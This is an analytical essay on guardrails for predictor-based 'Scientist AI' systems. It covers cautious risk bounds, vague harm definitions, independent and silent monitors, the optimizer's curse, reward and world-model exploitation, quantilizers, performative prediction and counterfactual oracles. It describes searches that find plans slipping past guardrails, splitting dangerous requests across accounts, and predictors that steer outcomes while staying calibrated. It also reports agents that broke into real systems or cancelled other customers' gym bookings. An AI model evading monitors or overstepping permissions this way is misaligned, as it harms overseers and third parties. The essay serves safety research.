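An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case the paper has a second method, which ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction β of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest forecast of harm among the theories it keeps. If β is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

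true probability of harm ≤ highest forecast among the theories kept,

at every step of the run. The proof relies on the fact that data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

With β = 5%, the method keeps the first two theories in the table and estimates the risk at 1%. With β = 0.4%, it keeps all three and estimates the risk at 55%. For 95% confidence, β must be below 0.5% if the true theory has a prior of 10%, and below five in 100 million if its prior is one in a million. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, and a prior that favours short descriptions gives complicated theories very little weight. A guardrail that relied on this guarantee might therefore have to keep a huge number of far-fetched theories.

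### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested both methods in a simulated game with ten slot-machine arms. The payouts depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible strings. The agent chooses at random but favours arms that it expects to pay well. If a payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. The game also ends after 25 rounds or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

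Across 10,000 games, the second method with a very small β rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With β close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With β in between, it performed about as well as the ordinary posterior average, sometimes slightly better or worse. The first method was about as conservative as the second with a small β, even though the first assumes independent data and the game violates that assumption.

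The estimates were also less cautious for dangerous actions, where caution mattered most. With a large β, the method often overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions but usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious methods to the average, but its setup favored the average. The agent's prior matched the way the game chose its hidden strings, so the average was already well calibrated. The cautious methods are most useful when the weights on the theories are wrong, and the experiment did not test that case.

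Even when a guardrail was given the true theory, explosions were common over long runs if it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds would be 93%.

The 2024 paper leaves open how to limit the number of harmless actions that such a guardrail blocks, though it suggests that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. It also says that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. The 2026 guardrail uses the posterior forecast with a margin for error, which is easier to compute but offers less protection if the posterior gives the true theory too little weight.

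### Who decides what counts as harm?

Even a cautious estimate covers only the harm event, H, that somebody has defined. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of H as a value judgement for people to make. They say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem, but that H need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This is reassuring for a predictor that answers questions, but an agent's decision rule searches for plans that reach the goal without triggering H, and that search puts optimisation pressure on the definition.

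One of the paper's sample harm events is that the system meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Because people could disagree about what "meaningfully" covers, an honest predictor would spread its probability over the possible readings. The paper predicts that any hazardous reading would push the guardrail towards withholding.

Vague wording can weaken the guardrail by making the baseline look worse. Suppose the company writes "a serious outage", and the predictor gives 60% to the reading "the whole site goes down" and 40% to "some customers cannot pay". If the system does nothing, the chance of a site-wide outage is 0.5% and the chance of payment failures is 15%, since the fault already affects payments. Full deployment raises these to 8% and 25%. Weighted by the probability of each reading, the chance of harm is 6.3% for doing nothing and 14.8% for full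 deployment. That is a rise of 0.95 in log-odds, so full deployment passes at α = 1. Under the first reading alone, the rise would be 2.85 and full deployment would fail. Checking each reading separately would avoid this problem.

Vague goals cause similar trouble. If "the site works" has a 70% chance of meaning that pages load and a 30% chance of meaning that customers can buy things, replacing the shop with a "back soon" page scores 70%. A real repair with a 60% chance of success would score lower.

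Even a clear definition may not distinguish harm from a record of harm. The 2024 paper considers one theory in which H means that harm occurred and another in which H means that the system recorded it. Both fit the data equally well while the recording works, but if it ever failed, the data would start to favour the second. An action that took the site down and disabled the monitoring would be harmful only under the first theory. With a small enough β, the cautious method would probably keep both theories until the recording failed, so it could block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering is harmful under the first theory.

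H also has to be either true or false, so a one-minute outage counts the same as a week-long one. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring and regulating AI risk, instead defines risk as the expected size of the harm. By that measure, a 1% chance of a week-long outage is about 5,000 times worse than a 2% chance of a one-minute outage. Someone still has to specify the harm and the acceptable budget for each field.

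Some harms have no clear event to forecast. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harm that develops through many uses and decisions, as when an institution's staff repeatedly follow similar AI recommendations until a bias becomes entrenched. Designers could define an event such as "by 2030, the rejection rate for this group has doubled", but they would have to anticipate the bias. The combined effect of these uses can also depend on their order, which makes it harder to assign each one a share of a risk budget.

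People leave much unstated, even in ordinary cases. In *AI Safety*, Qinghua Lu and Yoshua Bengio describe an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man up to third. He told it to undo this at once, but it couldn't restore the reservation. A guardrail checking only for "the booking system crashes" would have allowed the cancellation.

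### The same forecasts for a saboteur

LawZero writes that its training does not produce a sycophant, a schemer, or a saint. The predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it is not motivated to uphold that principle.

Someone who wanted to bring the website down could therefore use the same forecasts as the company. With "the site goes down" as the goal, the best of the four options is full deployment, with a forecast probability of 8%. The saboteur could also use the guardrail, with "the company finds out who did it" as the harm event. A more accurate predictor would help the saboteur as much as it helps the company.

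The 2026 paper excludes deliberate misuse and adversarial queries from its safety argument. The guardrail gives some protection against them if the operator runs the system on its own servers and users cannot edit the harm event. Even then, a user could split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and ask them from several accounts, so that no single account's history shows the whole project. The guardrail also has to distinguish between users who may type the same words, such as a toxicologist and a poisoner who claims to be one.

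### Checks that do not rely on the predictor

In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio place the predictor within a larger set of controls. People define the goals, the boundaries of what the system may do, the unacceptable harms, the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval. A "harness" controls which tools, data and network connections the system can use. Before an important action, independent verifiers and ordinary software check whether the system has permission and the right target, and whether conditions are as expected.

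These checks can catch errors that a truthful predictor would miss because it takes the context of a query as given. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which AI agents in cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of real organisations. The agents had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. A truthful predictor given the same false statement as context could have forecast almost no real-world harm. A simple program that tried to contact an outside address would have exposed the error.

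Lu and Bengio also propose a silent monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. The monitor cannot change what the agent sees, so the agent is less likely to notice it and behave differently. It reports to a person or an external control system by a separate route.

A second check helps more when its mistakes are independent of the guardrail's. If the guardrail misses 5% of harmful actions and an independent check misses 10%, 0.5% get past both. If the second check is another model trained on the same data, the two may miss many of the same actions, and close to 5% could get past both. A permission check written in ordinary code is less likely to share a neural network's mistakes, but it covers only what its programmers thought to forbid. In the gym case, the booking system never checked whether the agent had the right to cancel another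 customer's reservation.

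## What happens when the search for good plans finds the predictor's mistakes?

Developers usually measure a predictor's accuracy on typical questions, but a scaffold that searches for plans acts on the plan with the best forecast, which is not typical. A plan can have an excellent forecast because it is excellent or because the predictor is wrong about it, and the more plans the scaffold compares, the more likely it is to come across such a mistake.

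### A 1% miss rate and a thousand plans

Suppose the website company's guardrail catches 99% of harmful patches and misses 1%. If a search produces 100 harmful patches and the guardrail's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

With 1,000 harmful patches, the chance is 99.996%.

These figures depend heavily on the guardrail's errors being independent. If the 100 patches fall into ten families, and the guardrail either catches or misses each family as a whole, the chance that at least one patch gets through drops to 9.6%. If all 100 depend on a single judgement, the chance stays at 1%, but if that judgement is wrong, all 100 patches pass, and so will similar patches later.

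The calculation gives the chance that a harmful patch passes, but the chance that the scaffold installs it also depends on how the scaffold chooses among the patches that pass. Suppose one harmful patch passes along with 800 harmless ones. A scaffold choosing at random would install the harmful patch about once in 800 decisions. But if that patch skips a slow backup, it may have the highest forecast chance of finishing the repair on time. A rule that picks the patch with the highest forecast would then install it every time.

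Search also weakens the argument that dangerous predictors are rare. In the mental-health chatbot example, severe harm requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements, which independent 1% errors would almost never produce. Now suppose that, for each of the 10,000 judgements, a search tries 1,000 harmful outputs and releases one that passes. The chance of finding one every time is

(1 − 0.99^1,000)^10,000 ≈ 65%.

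The predictor's errors are still uncoordinated, but the search selects and combines them. This is a worst case because it assumes that the search targets harmful outputs and has many independent outputs to try. It does not contradict the safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues, which covers neither uncoordinated errors nor agentic scaffolds. An agent built on the predictor would therefore need a separate safety argument.

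### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the plan with the highest forecast tends to select an overestimate even when every plan is harmless. Suppose 100 patches each have a true 90% chance of fixing the fault. Each forecast has an independent random error, equally likely to raise or lower it, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The forecasts are correct on average, but the highest is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, at about 95%.

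Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. For equally good plans with bell-shaped errors, the expected disappointment grows slowly with the number of plans:

| Number of plans | Average overrating of the best-looking plan, in standard deviations |
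|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

It can grow much faster if very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies.

The effect is smaller when the plans differ in quality, because the best plan is then often chosen for its actual quality. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that with three options the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper had understated these last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05.

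If all the patches are equally good, the only harm in picking an overrated one is that the company expects too much. Picking the patch with the highest forecast does more damage when some plans are harder to forecast than others. Suppose there are ten routine patches with a true 90% chance of success and a forecast error of one point, and ten unusual patches with a true 80% chance and an error of ten points. On average, the highest forecast is 91.5% among the routine patches and about 95% among the unusual ones. The scaffold picks an unusual patch about three-quarters of the time, so its overall success rate is about 83%, compared with 90% for picking a routine patch at random.

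Errors that the plans share distort the ranking less. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. If the errors on the 100 patches had a correlation of 0.75, the best-looking patch would be overrated by half as much, about 1.25 standard deviations. But a shared error can still defeat a fixed cap. If the predictor forecasts half the true risk of every action, a 2% cap allows actions with a true risk of 4%. The log-odds guardrail is less vulnerable because an equal shift in both of its forecasts cancels out.

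Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose the patches' true chances average 90% and vary with a standard deviation of two points, and the forecast errors are the same size. A forecast of 96% then becomes

90 + (2² / (2² + 2²)) × (96 − 90) = 93%.

With the right prior, these adjusted forecasts are correct on average, even for the plan that ranks highest. An exact Bayesian posterior already includes this adjustment, so LawZero's training target would avoid the optimizer's curse if its prior were right. But a trained network only approximates that target, and a search tends to pick plans for which the approximation is too optimistic.

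### Planners that exploit world models

This happens in practice with world models, which are networks that predict the outcome of a sequence of actions. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that use these models to search for action sequences. In one task, an agent had to get through a door in a wall to reach a goal. In each round, the planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted endings were closest to the goal, and used them to guide the next round's samples.

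The researchers executed the planner's current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predictions kept improving. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved in at least one round.

At round 10, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans remained when the plans were executed. At round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly based on the model's errors.

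The cause was faulty training data. In the recordings, the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and still had a normal error on held-out data. Correcting the positions and continuing to train the model raised the success rate to 82%.

Not every planner had this weakness. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

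*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. It proves that when policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, except for models that preserve reality's whole ranking and trivial cases in which all policies are equally good. However, the theorem does not show that a planner will find the misranked pair or that the difference matters.

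A second result limits the size of the reversals. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error about what any action leads to, measured as a difference in probability. Reversals larger than ε are impossible up to a planning horizon of

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 1% and ε = 1 (the maximum reward for one step), H is 11 steps. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends H to only 101 steps. This supports limiting how far ahead a scaffold plans, even if its predictor is very accurate.

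### Policies that exploit reward models

Training a policy is also a search. Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues studied this process using a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges. They found that as optimisation continued, the quality of the answers, as judged by the gold model, first rose and then stalled or fell.

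Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more preference data would help. In their model, the improvement in true quality is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in answer quality, K measures how far training may move the policy from its starting point, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data's limit by only about 40%. A scaling law of this form fitted their experiments closely, with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge.

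The same pattern appears when the reward comes from a written rubric. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then fell, while the score the policy was optimising rose to 72%.

These experiments show that a model can pass ordinary accuracy tests and still make poor predictions about the plans that a search selects. None of them used a predictor trained by LawZero's method.

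### Refusing and penalising uncertain forecasts

One defence is to have the predictor attach an error bar to each forecast, so that the scaffold can refuse to act when the bar is too wide. In the example with twenty patches, rejecting any patch with an error bar above five points would leave only the routine ones. But if the company faced a new kind of fault for which every patch was unusual, this rule would reject them all.

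A pessimistic estimate instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. With a penalty of two standard deviations, the best-looking routine patch drops from 91.5% to 89.5% and the best-looking unusual one from about 95% to 75%, so the scaffold would choose the routine patch. The drawback is that it could never choose an unusual patch here, because even a forecast of 100% would drop to 80%. For forecasts of harm, the scaffold would add the penalty, which has a similar effect to using the most alarming plausible theory.

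Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism on language models that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest reward-model score. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then penalized answers with large prediction errors, which they took as a sign of unfamiliarity. On school mathematics problems, the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best but 71.5% when choosing among 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%.

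On a set of harder reasoning problems outside the second network's training data, choosing among 512 answers with the reward model alone gave 1.7% accuracy. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1%. The reward model's scores were misleading on these problems, and the penalty only partly corrected for them.

The penalty also has to grow with the number of plans searched. Two standard deviations would be a reasonable margin for a single forecast, but the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans is overrated by 3.2 standard deviations on average.

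### Searching less

Stopping the search early is simpler. In the wall task, stopping at a round chosen on separate problems raised the success rate from 39% to 56%. But no single stopping rule suits every case. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as optimisation gets stronger, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

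*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using an audit sample to check how well scores match true quality among the top-scoring candidates. The website company would check the forecasts for its highest-ranked patches instead of the average forecast. The audit would work for failed repairs, which are common enough to count, but a sample of a few hundred patches would probably contain no catastrophes.

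### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more formal way to limit optimisation, called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution of plans, such as those human engineers would propose, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

If the base distribution γ produces plan a with probability γ(a), the quantilizer chooses that plan with probability at most γ(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm h(a) of each plan and adding up gives

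expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution,

provided that h(a) is never negative. Suppose one in 10,000 of the engineers' patches would destroy customer data. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose such a patch at most once in 1,000 decisions, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 100. A rule that took the best-looking patch could choose one every time.

The bound holds however wrong the forecasts are, and no other remedy here has such a guarantee. A scaffold can get a similar guarantee by drawing N plans from the base distribution and choosing the one with the best forecast, since this makes any plan at most N times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw.

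But the guarantee requires a trustworthy base distribution, so it is poorly suited to an untrusted proposer. If 5% of a proposer's patches opened a secret remote-access account, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose one of those patches up to half the time. The factor of 1/q also limits how often the quantilizer succeeds. If only one in 1,000 of the engineers' patches would work, the same quantilizer would pick a working one at most 1% of the time.

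If a scaffold quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan separately, it could make a particular harmful sequence up to ten billion times as likely. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but the risk still accumulates over many decisions. MIRI acknowledges in *New paper* (2015), its announcement of Taylor's work, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simple games, using human play as the base distribution. In a pinball game, a reinforcement learner could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Quantilizers achieved the designer's real aim better than reinforcement learning in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation of the human players in only one game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

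### One network for the policy and the guardrail

A scaffold might compare 1,000 plans before acting, but a separately trained policy could search more dangerously, making millions of attempts to get past the guardrail. To address this, Bengio proposes training the policy and the guardrail as one network, so that developers can hold the policy back where the guardrail is uncertain.

How much a shared network helps depends on how strongly the policy favours high forecasts. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, ten of which are harmful. The network correctly gives each of the other 990 a 50% chance of achieving the goal safely, but wrongly gives each harmful plan a 99% chance. A policy that always takes the highest forecast will always choose a harmful plan. A policy that chooses plans in proportion to their forecasts will choose a harmful one about 2% of the time. If developers made that policy favour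 high forecasts more strongly by raising each forecast to the tenth power, it would choose a harmful plan about 90% of the time.

Sharing a network therefore doesn't by itself stop the policy from selecting for the predictor's mistakes. Developers would still have to limit how hard the policy optimises, and they would face pressure to loosen that limit, because a policy that chooses more decisively will usually get more done when the forecasts are right.

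The design also makes the monitor less independent of the agent it watches. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin argued that a monitor built very differently from the agent is valuable as an independent judge, and Bengio agreed. Developers could keep the shared network and add a separate monitor, as long as they never train the policy on the monitor's decisions.

### Can a predictor know where it is wrong?

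Several of these remedies require the predictor to detect which of its own forecasts are unreliable. Bengio said in the interview that he has a recipe for training it to estimate its uncertainty, but that his safety argument does not formally need a guarantee for those estimates.

The experiments suggest that a model can often recognise unfamiliar cases but has more trouble recognising which plans will fail once a search has selected them. Tian and colleagues tried to distinguish failing plans from successful ones using only the world model's predictions. The predicted distance from the goal scored 51% on the wall task and 55% on a task with a robot arm, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The best of the other scores reached 56% and 63%. The predictions contained little further evidence of failure because the planner had already used them to select plans whose predicted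 futures looked right.

Penalising plans on which five versions of the world model disagreed did somewhat better, raising success on the wall task from 39% to 61%. A different check raised it to 76%. A small extra network inferred how much total action would be needed to get from each predicted scene to the next, and plans whose actual actions did not match were penalised. This check worked without correcting the faulty data, but it brought no significant gain for the six planners that had few such failures, and it lowered success for some of them.

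The hardest errors for a predictor to detect would be those that come from its data. If LawZero's dataset labelled a false claim as a fact, even an error bar based on the ideal posterior would show no uncertainty about it.

An error estimate is also a forecast, so a search can find plans that get past it. Suppose it catches 90% of the harmful plans that the guardrail misses, and its mistakes are independent. The miss rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but a search that produces 1,000 harmful plans instead of 100 again has a 63% chance of finding one that passes.

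New measurements are more useful because the search has not used them to choose a patch. If the scaffold picks an unusual patch with a forecast of 95%, repeated trials on realistic test copies of the website should show a success rate closer to 80%. But the company would have to limit how many patches it tested this way. If the scaffold ran noisy tests on hundreds of patches and installed the one with the best result, that result would suffer from the optimizer's curse too.

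## What happens when a forecast changes what it forecasts?

A forecast that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure, because depositors who read it may rush to withdraw their money. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The forecasts in the website system are also performative, because the scaffold acts on them.

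### Several forecasts can all be right

Suppose a predictor announces a probability q that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. Depositors react to the announcement, and the true probability becomes

f(q) = 0.05 + 0.9 × (3q² − 2q³).

If the predictor announces 20%, the true probability is 14%, and if it announces 60%, the true probability is 63%, so both forecasts are wrong. Let f(q) be the true probability when the predictor announces q. An announcement is correct only if f(q) = q, which makes it a fixed point of f. The fixed points are at about 6%, 50% and 94%.

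Accuracy gives no reason to choose 6% over 94%. If the predictor announced 94% for 100 such banks, about 94 would suffer runs, and an auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes would find an excellent record. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

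The developers could try to choose a forecast by trial and error, announcing a number, observing how often runs follow and announcing that frequency next time. Their first guess would then determine whether most of the banks survived. If they started at 20%, the forecasts would fall to 14%, 10% and 8% and settle at 6%. If they started at 60%, the forecasts would climb to 94%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model when the training loss is smooth and strongly convex and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. But a stable model can still perform badly. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining converges to the model with the highest possible loss on the data that results from using it.

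### Rewarding accuracy can reward steering

A common way to grade a forecast is by its squared error, (q − outcome)², where q is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the lowest expected penalty only by reporting the true probability.

For a self-consistent forecast p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p). This is 0.056 at both 6% and 94%, so the penalty doesn't favour a healthy bank over a run. Suppose instead that a forecast of 100% caused a run 98% of the time rather than 95%. The highest self-consistent forecast would rise to about 98%, with an expected penalty of 0.02, while the lowest would stay near 6%. A predictor trained to minimise its penalty after its forecast is released would then do better by announcing a run and causing it.

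Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about a forecasting system that changes what it forecasts. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* says the system was ostensibly set up to maximise accuracy, and describes two ways it interferes with the world. Its answers influence events (for example, stocks rise because it forecast a rise), and it nudges the world towards whatever is easier to predict.

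John_Maxwell (2019) replied to the story in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* by considering a predictor whose model of the world includes something called the Predict-O-Matic but does not identify it as itself. Such a predictor would have no reason to plan around its own influence. However, a predictor can come to steer outcomes without recognizing itself, for instance if developers keep whichever version has the best live record.

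The research field that grew out of the 2020 paper mostly has a different aim, which is to find algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). The predictor that causes bank runs counts as a success by that standard.

A forecast that gets the best score may not even be honest. For the original bank, announcing 1.4% makes the true probability 5.1% and gives an expected penalty of 0.049, which is lower than the 0.056 for the consistent forecast of 6%. The low announcement calms depositors, and the safer bank is easier to predict. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero shows how large this distortion is:

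f(q) − q = f′(q) × (½ − q),

where f′(q) is the number of points the true probability moves for each point the forecast moves. Here it is 0.075, which gives a gap of 3.6 percentage points. If the influence never exceeded 0.1, the gap could not exceed five points.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that resulted from it averaged 0.10.

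For yes-or-no questions where the forecast's influence has a known limit, some scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes. But these rules penalise misreports far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. If the true probability can move point for point with the forecast, one such rule that keeps the error below a percentage point penalises a small misreport near two-thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the yes-or-no case and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

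Oesterheld and colleagues also analyse training methods that alternate between improving the forecast with the outcome probabilities held fixed and updating those probabilities. Under suitable conditions, these methods end at a self-consistent forecast. Which one they reach depends on arbitrary factors such as the starting point, but the training does not search for the forecast whose effects are most rewarding.

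### Oracles scored only when nobody reads them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the incentive by scoring only unread answers. They assume the worst about the oracle: it wants to escape, and some answer it could give would persuade people to release it. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally triggers an "erasure". An automated system then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is therefore

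R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score comparing the answer o with the true value F. A persuasive answer earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward whenever anyone reads it. Its best strategy is to report the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer.

If the bank has a 5% chance of a run when nobody publishes a forecast, this counterfactual oracle predicts 5%. Publishing that forecast raises the chance to only 5.7%, so it is still useful. In other cases, the oracle's forecast can be much further off. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors responded to forecasts. A company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the network learned to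 predict 6, and the company then made 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody read, but not on published ones.

For warnings, people often want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks hopes the predictions will prevent themselves from coming true. A 40% chance of flooding if nobody reads the forecast is a good reason to build a dam, even though the dam will make the actual chance lower.

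The design has practical limits. The automated system must be able to score the answer without human help, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment during erasures. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. And if erasures happen once in 1,000 questions, the oracle gets feedback only that often. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so its users never lose a real answer.

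Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of approved answers. This leaves little room for persuasion, but an approved answer such as "94%" could still cause a bank run. They therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

### Asking what each answer would cause

The Scientist AI's scaffold would instead ask the predictor about the effects of its possible answers. Each query treats the release of an answer as an intervention: if the announced probability were 20%, how likely would a run be? The correct response is 14%. Every such query has a single correct response, so performativity does not make the predictor's training target ambiguous. The scaffold then looks for announcements that satisfy

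q = Q(run | x, do(announce q)),

which for this bank are 6%, 50% and 94%.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between equally accurate forecasts to the scaffold's audited criteria, which may favour the one with the lowest probability of harm. If the harm is a bank run, the scaffold would then announce 6%. This still steers the outcome, but people can read the reason in the code. Someone who stood to profit from the bank's collapse could rewrite the code to announce 94%, and the forecast would be just as accurate.

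Sometimes the only consistent answer is harmful. Suppose depositors were already nervous, so that

f(q) = 0.13 + 0.82 × (3q² − 2q³).

The only self-consistent forecast is now 94%. If the chance of a run would be 13% without the forecast, the guardrail should block its release.

There may also be no consistent answer. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the announced probability of a run is above 30%. The chance of a run is 2% with a rescue and 40% without one. Any announcement up to 30% is then too low, and any higher one is too high. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold release the answer closest to the probability that results from announcing it. Here that is 30%, which is ten points too low.

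Two conditional forecasts would be more useful, 40% without a rescue and 2% with one. Both are correct whatever the regulator does after reading them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a similar example about Covid-19 forecasts and social distancing. They prove that when a forecast affects the outcome only through an action, and nothing else links the forecast to the outcome, forecasts conditional on that action always have a correct answer. If we know only which variables can influence which, a correct answer is guaranteed only under this condition.

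### What the symmetry condition rules out

The scaffold's choice is meaningful only if the predictor's answers have not been distorted in a way that already determines it. Consequence-invariance, the formal symmetry behind LawZero's training rule, is meant to prevent such distortion. The paper illustrates the symmetry with a marker on a number line, and the same example shows how much a hidden goal could achieve without it.

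At each step, the marker moves right with whatever probability the released forecast gives, if that probability is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct once released. A predictor could stay perfectly calibrated while driving the marker towards +5, by forecasting a 75% chance of a move to the right whenever the marker was below +5 and a 25% chance whenever it was above.

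The symmetry swaps left and right in all the future random events and in the released forecasts. This leaves the prior unchanged, provided that the prior treats all possible released forecasts as equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor must answer a question and its mirror image in the same way, so

Q(right | marker at z) = 1 − Q(right | marker at −z).

The forecasts for −3 and +3 must therefore add up to 100%, and the forecast at 0 must be 50%:

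| Pattern of forecasts | Right from −3 | Right from 0 | Right from +3 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards +5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | No |
| Steer towards 0 | 75% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Steer away from 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Yes |

The second row shows one of the two limits that Bengio and colleagues state, since 0 is its own mirror image. The third row is also a concern because a predictor following it favours neither left nor right, but makes the marker's path more predictable by pushing it further in whichever direction it has already gone. The condition prevents the predictor from favouring one side, but not from making the world easier to predict.

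The other stated limit is that the protection grows with the number of alternatives queries can describe. On the number line, +5 has one such alternative, −5. In a second example, the marker moves around a circle and gets a random starting offset after deployment, so every position can trade places with every other and the predictor cannot favour any of them.

Most real events are less symmetrical. For example, a bank run with a 5% chance has no obvious counterpart. A swap could exchange it with other possible futures whose combined probability is 5%, but this constrains the predictor only if a query can describe those futures.

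### Does the predictor forecast a world it is not in?

A predictor that ignores its own influence forecasts what would happen without its forecast. The counterfactual oracle can fairly be criticized for this, because it predicts 6 when the company will make 7.8.

It applies less well to the Scientist AI, because the predictor takes its own influence into account when it forecasts, and only the feedback that trains it leaves that influence out. An economist can predict how markets will react to a report without being paid according to the reaction. Similarly, the predictor can correctly predict that announcing 94% would cause a run, while its training does not reward it for the run.

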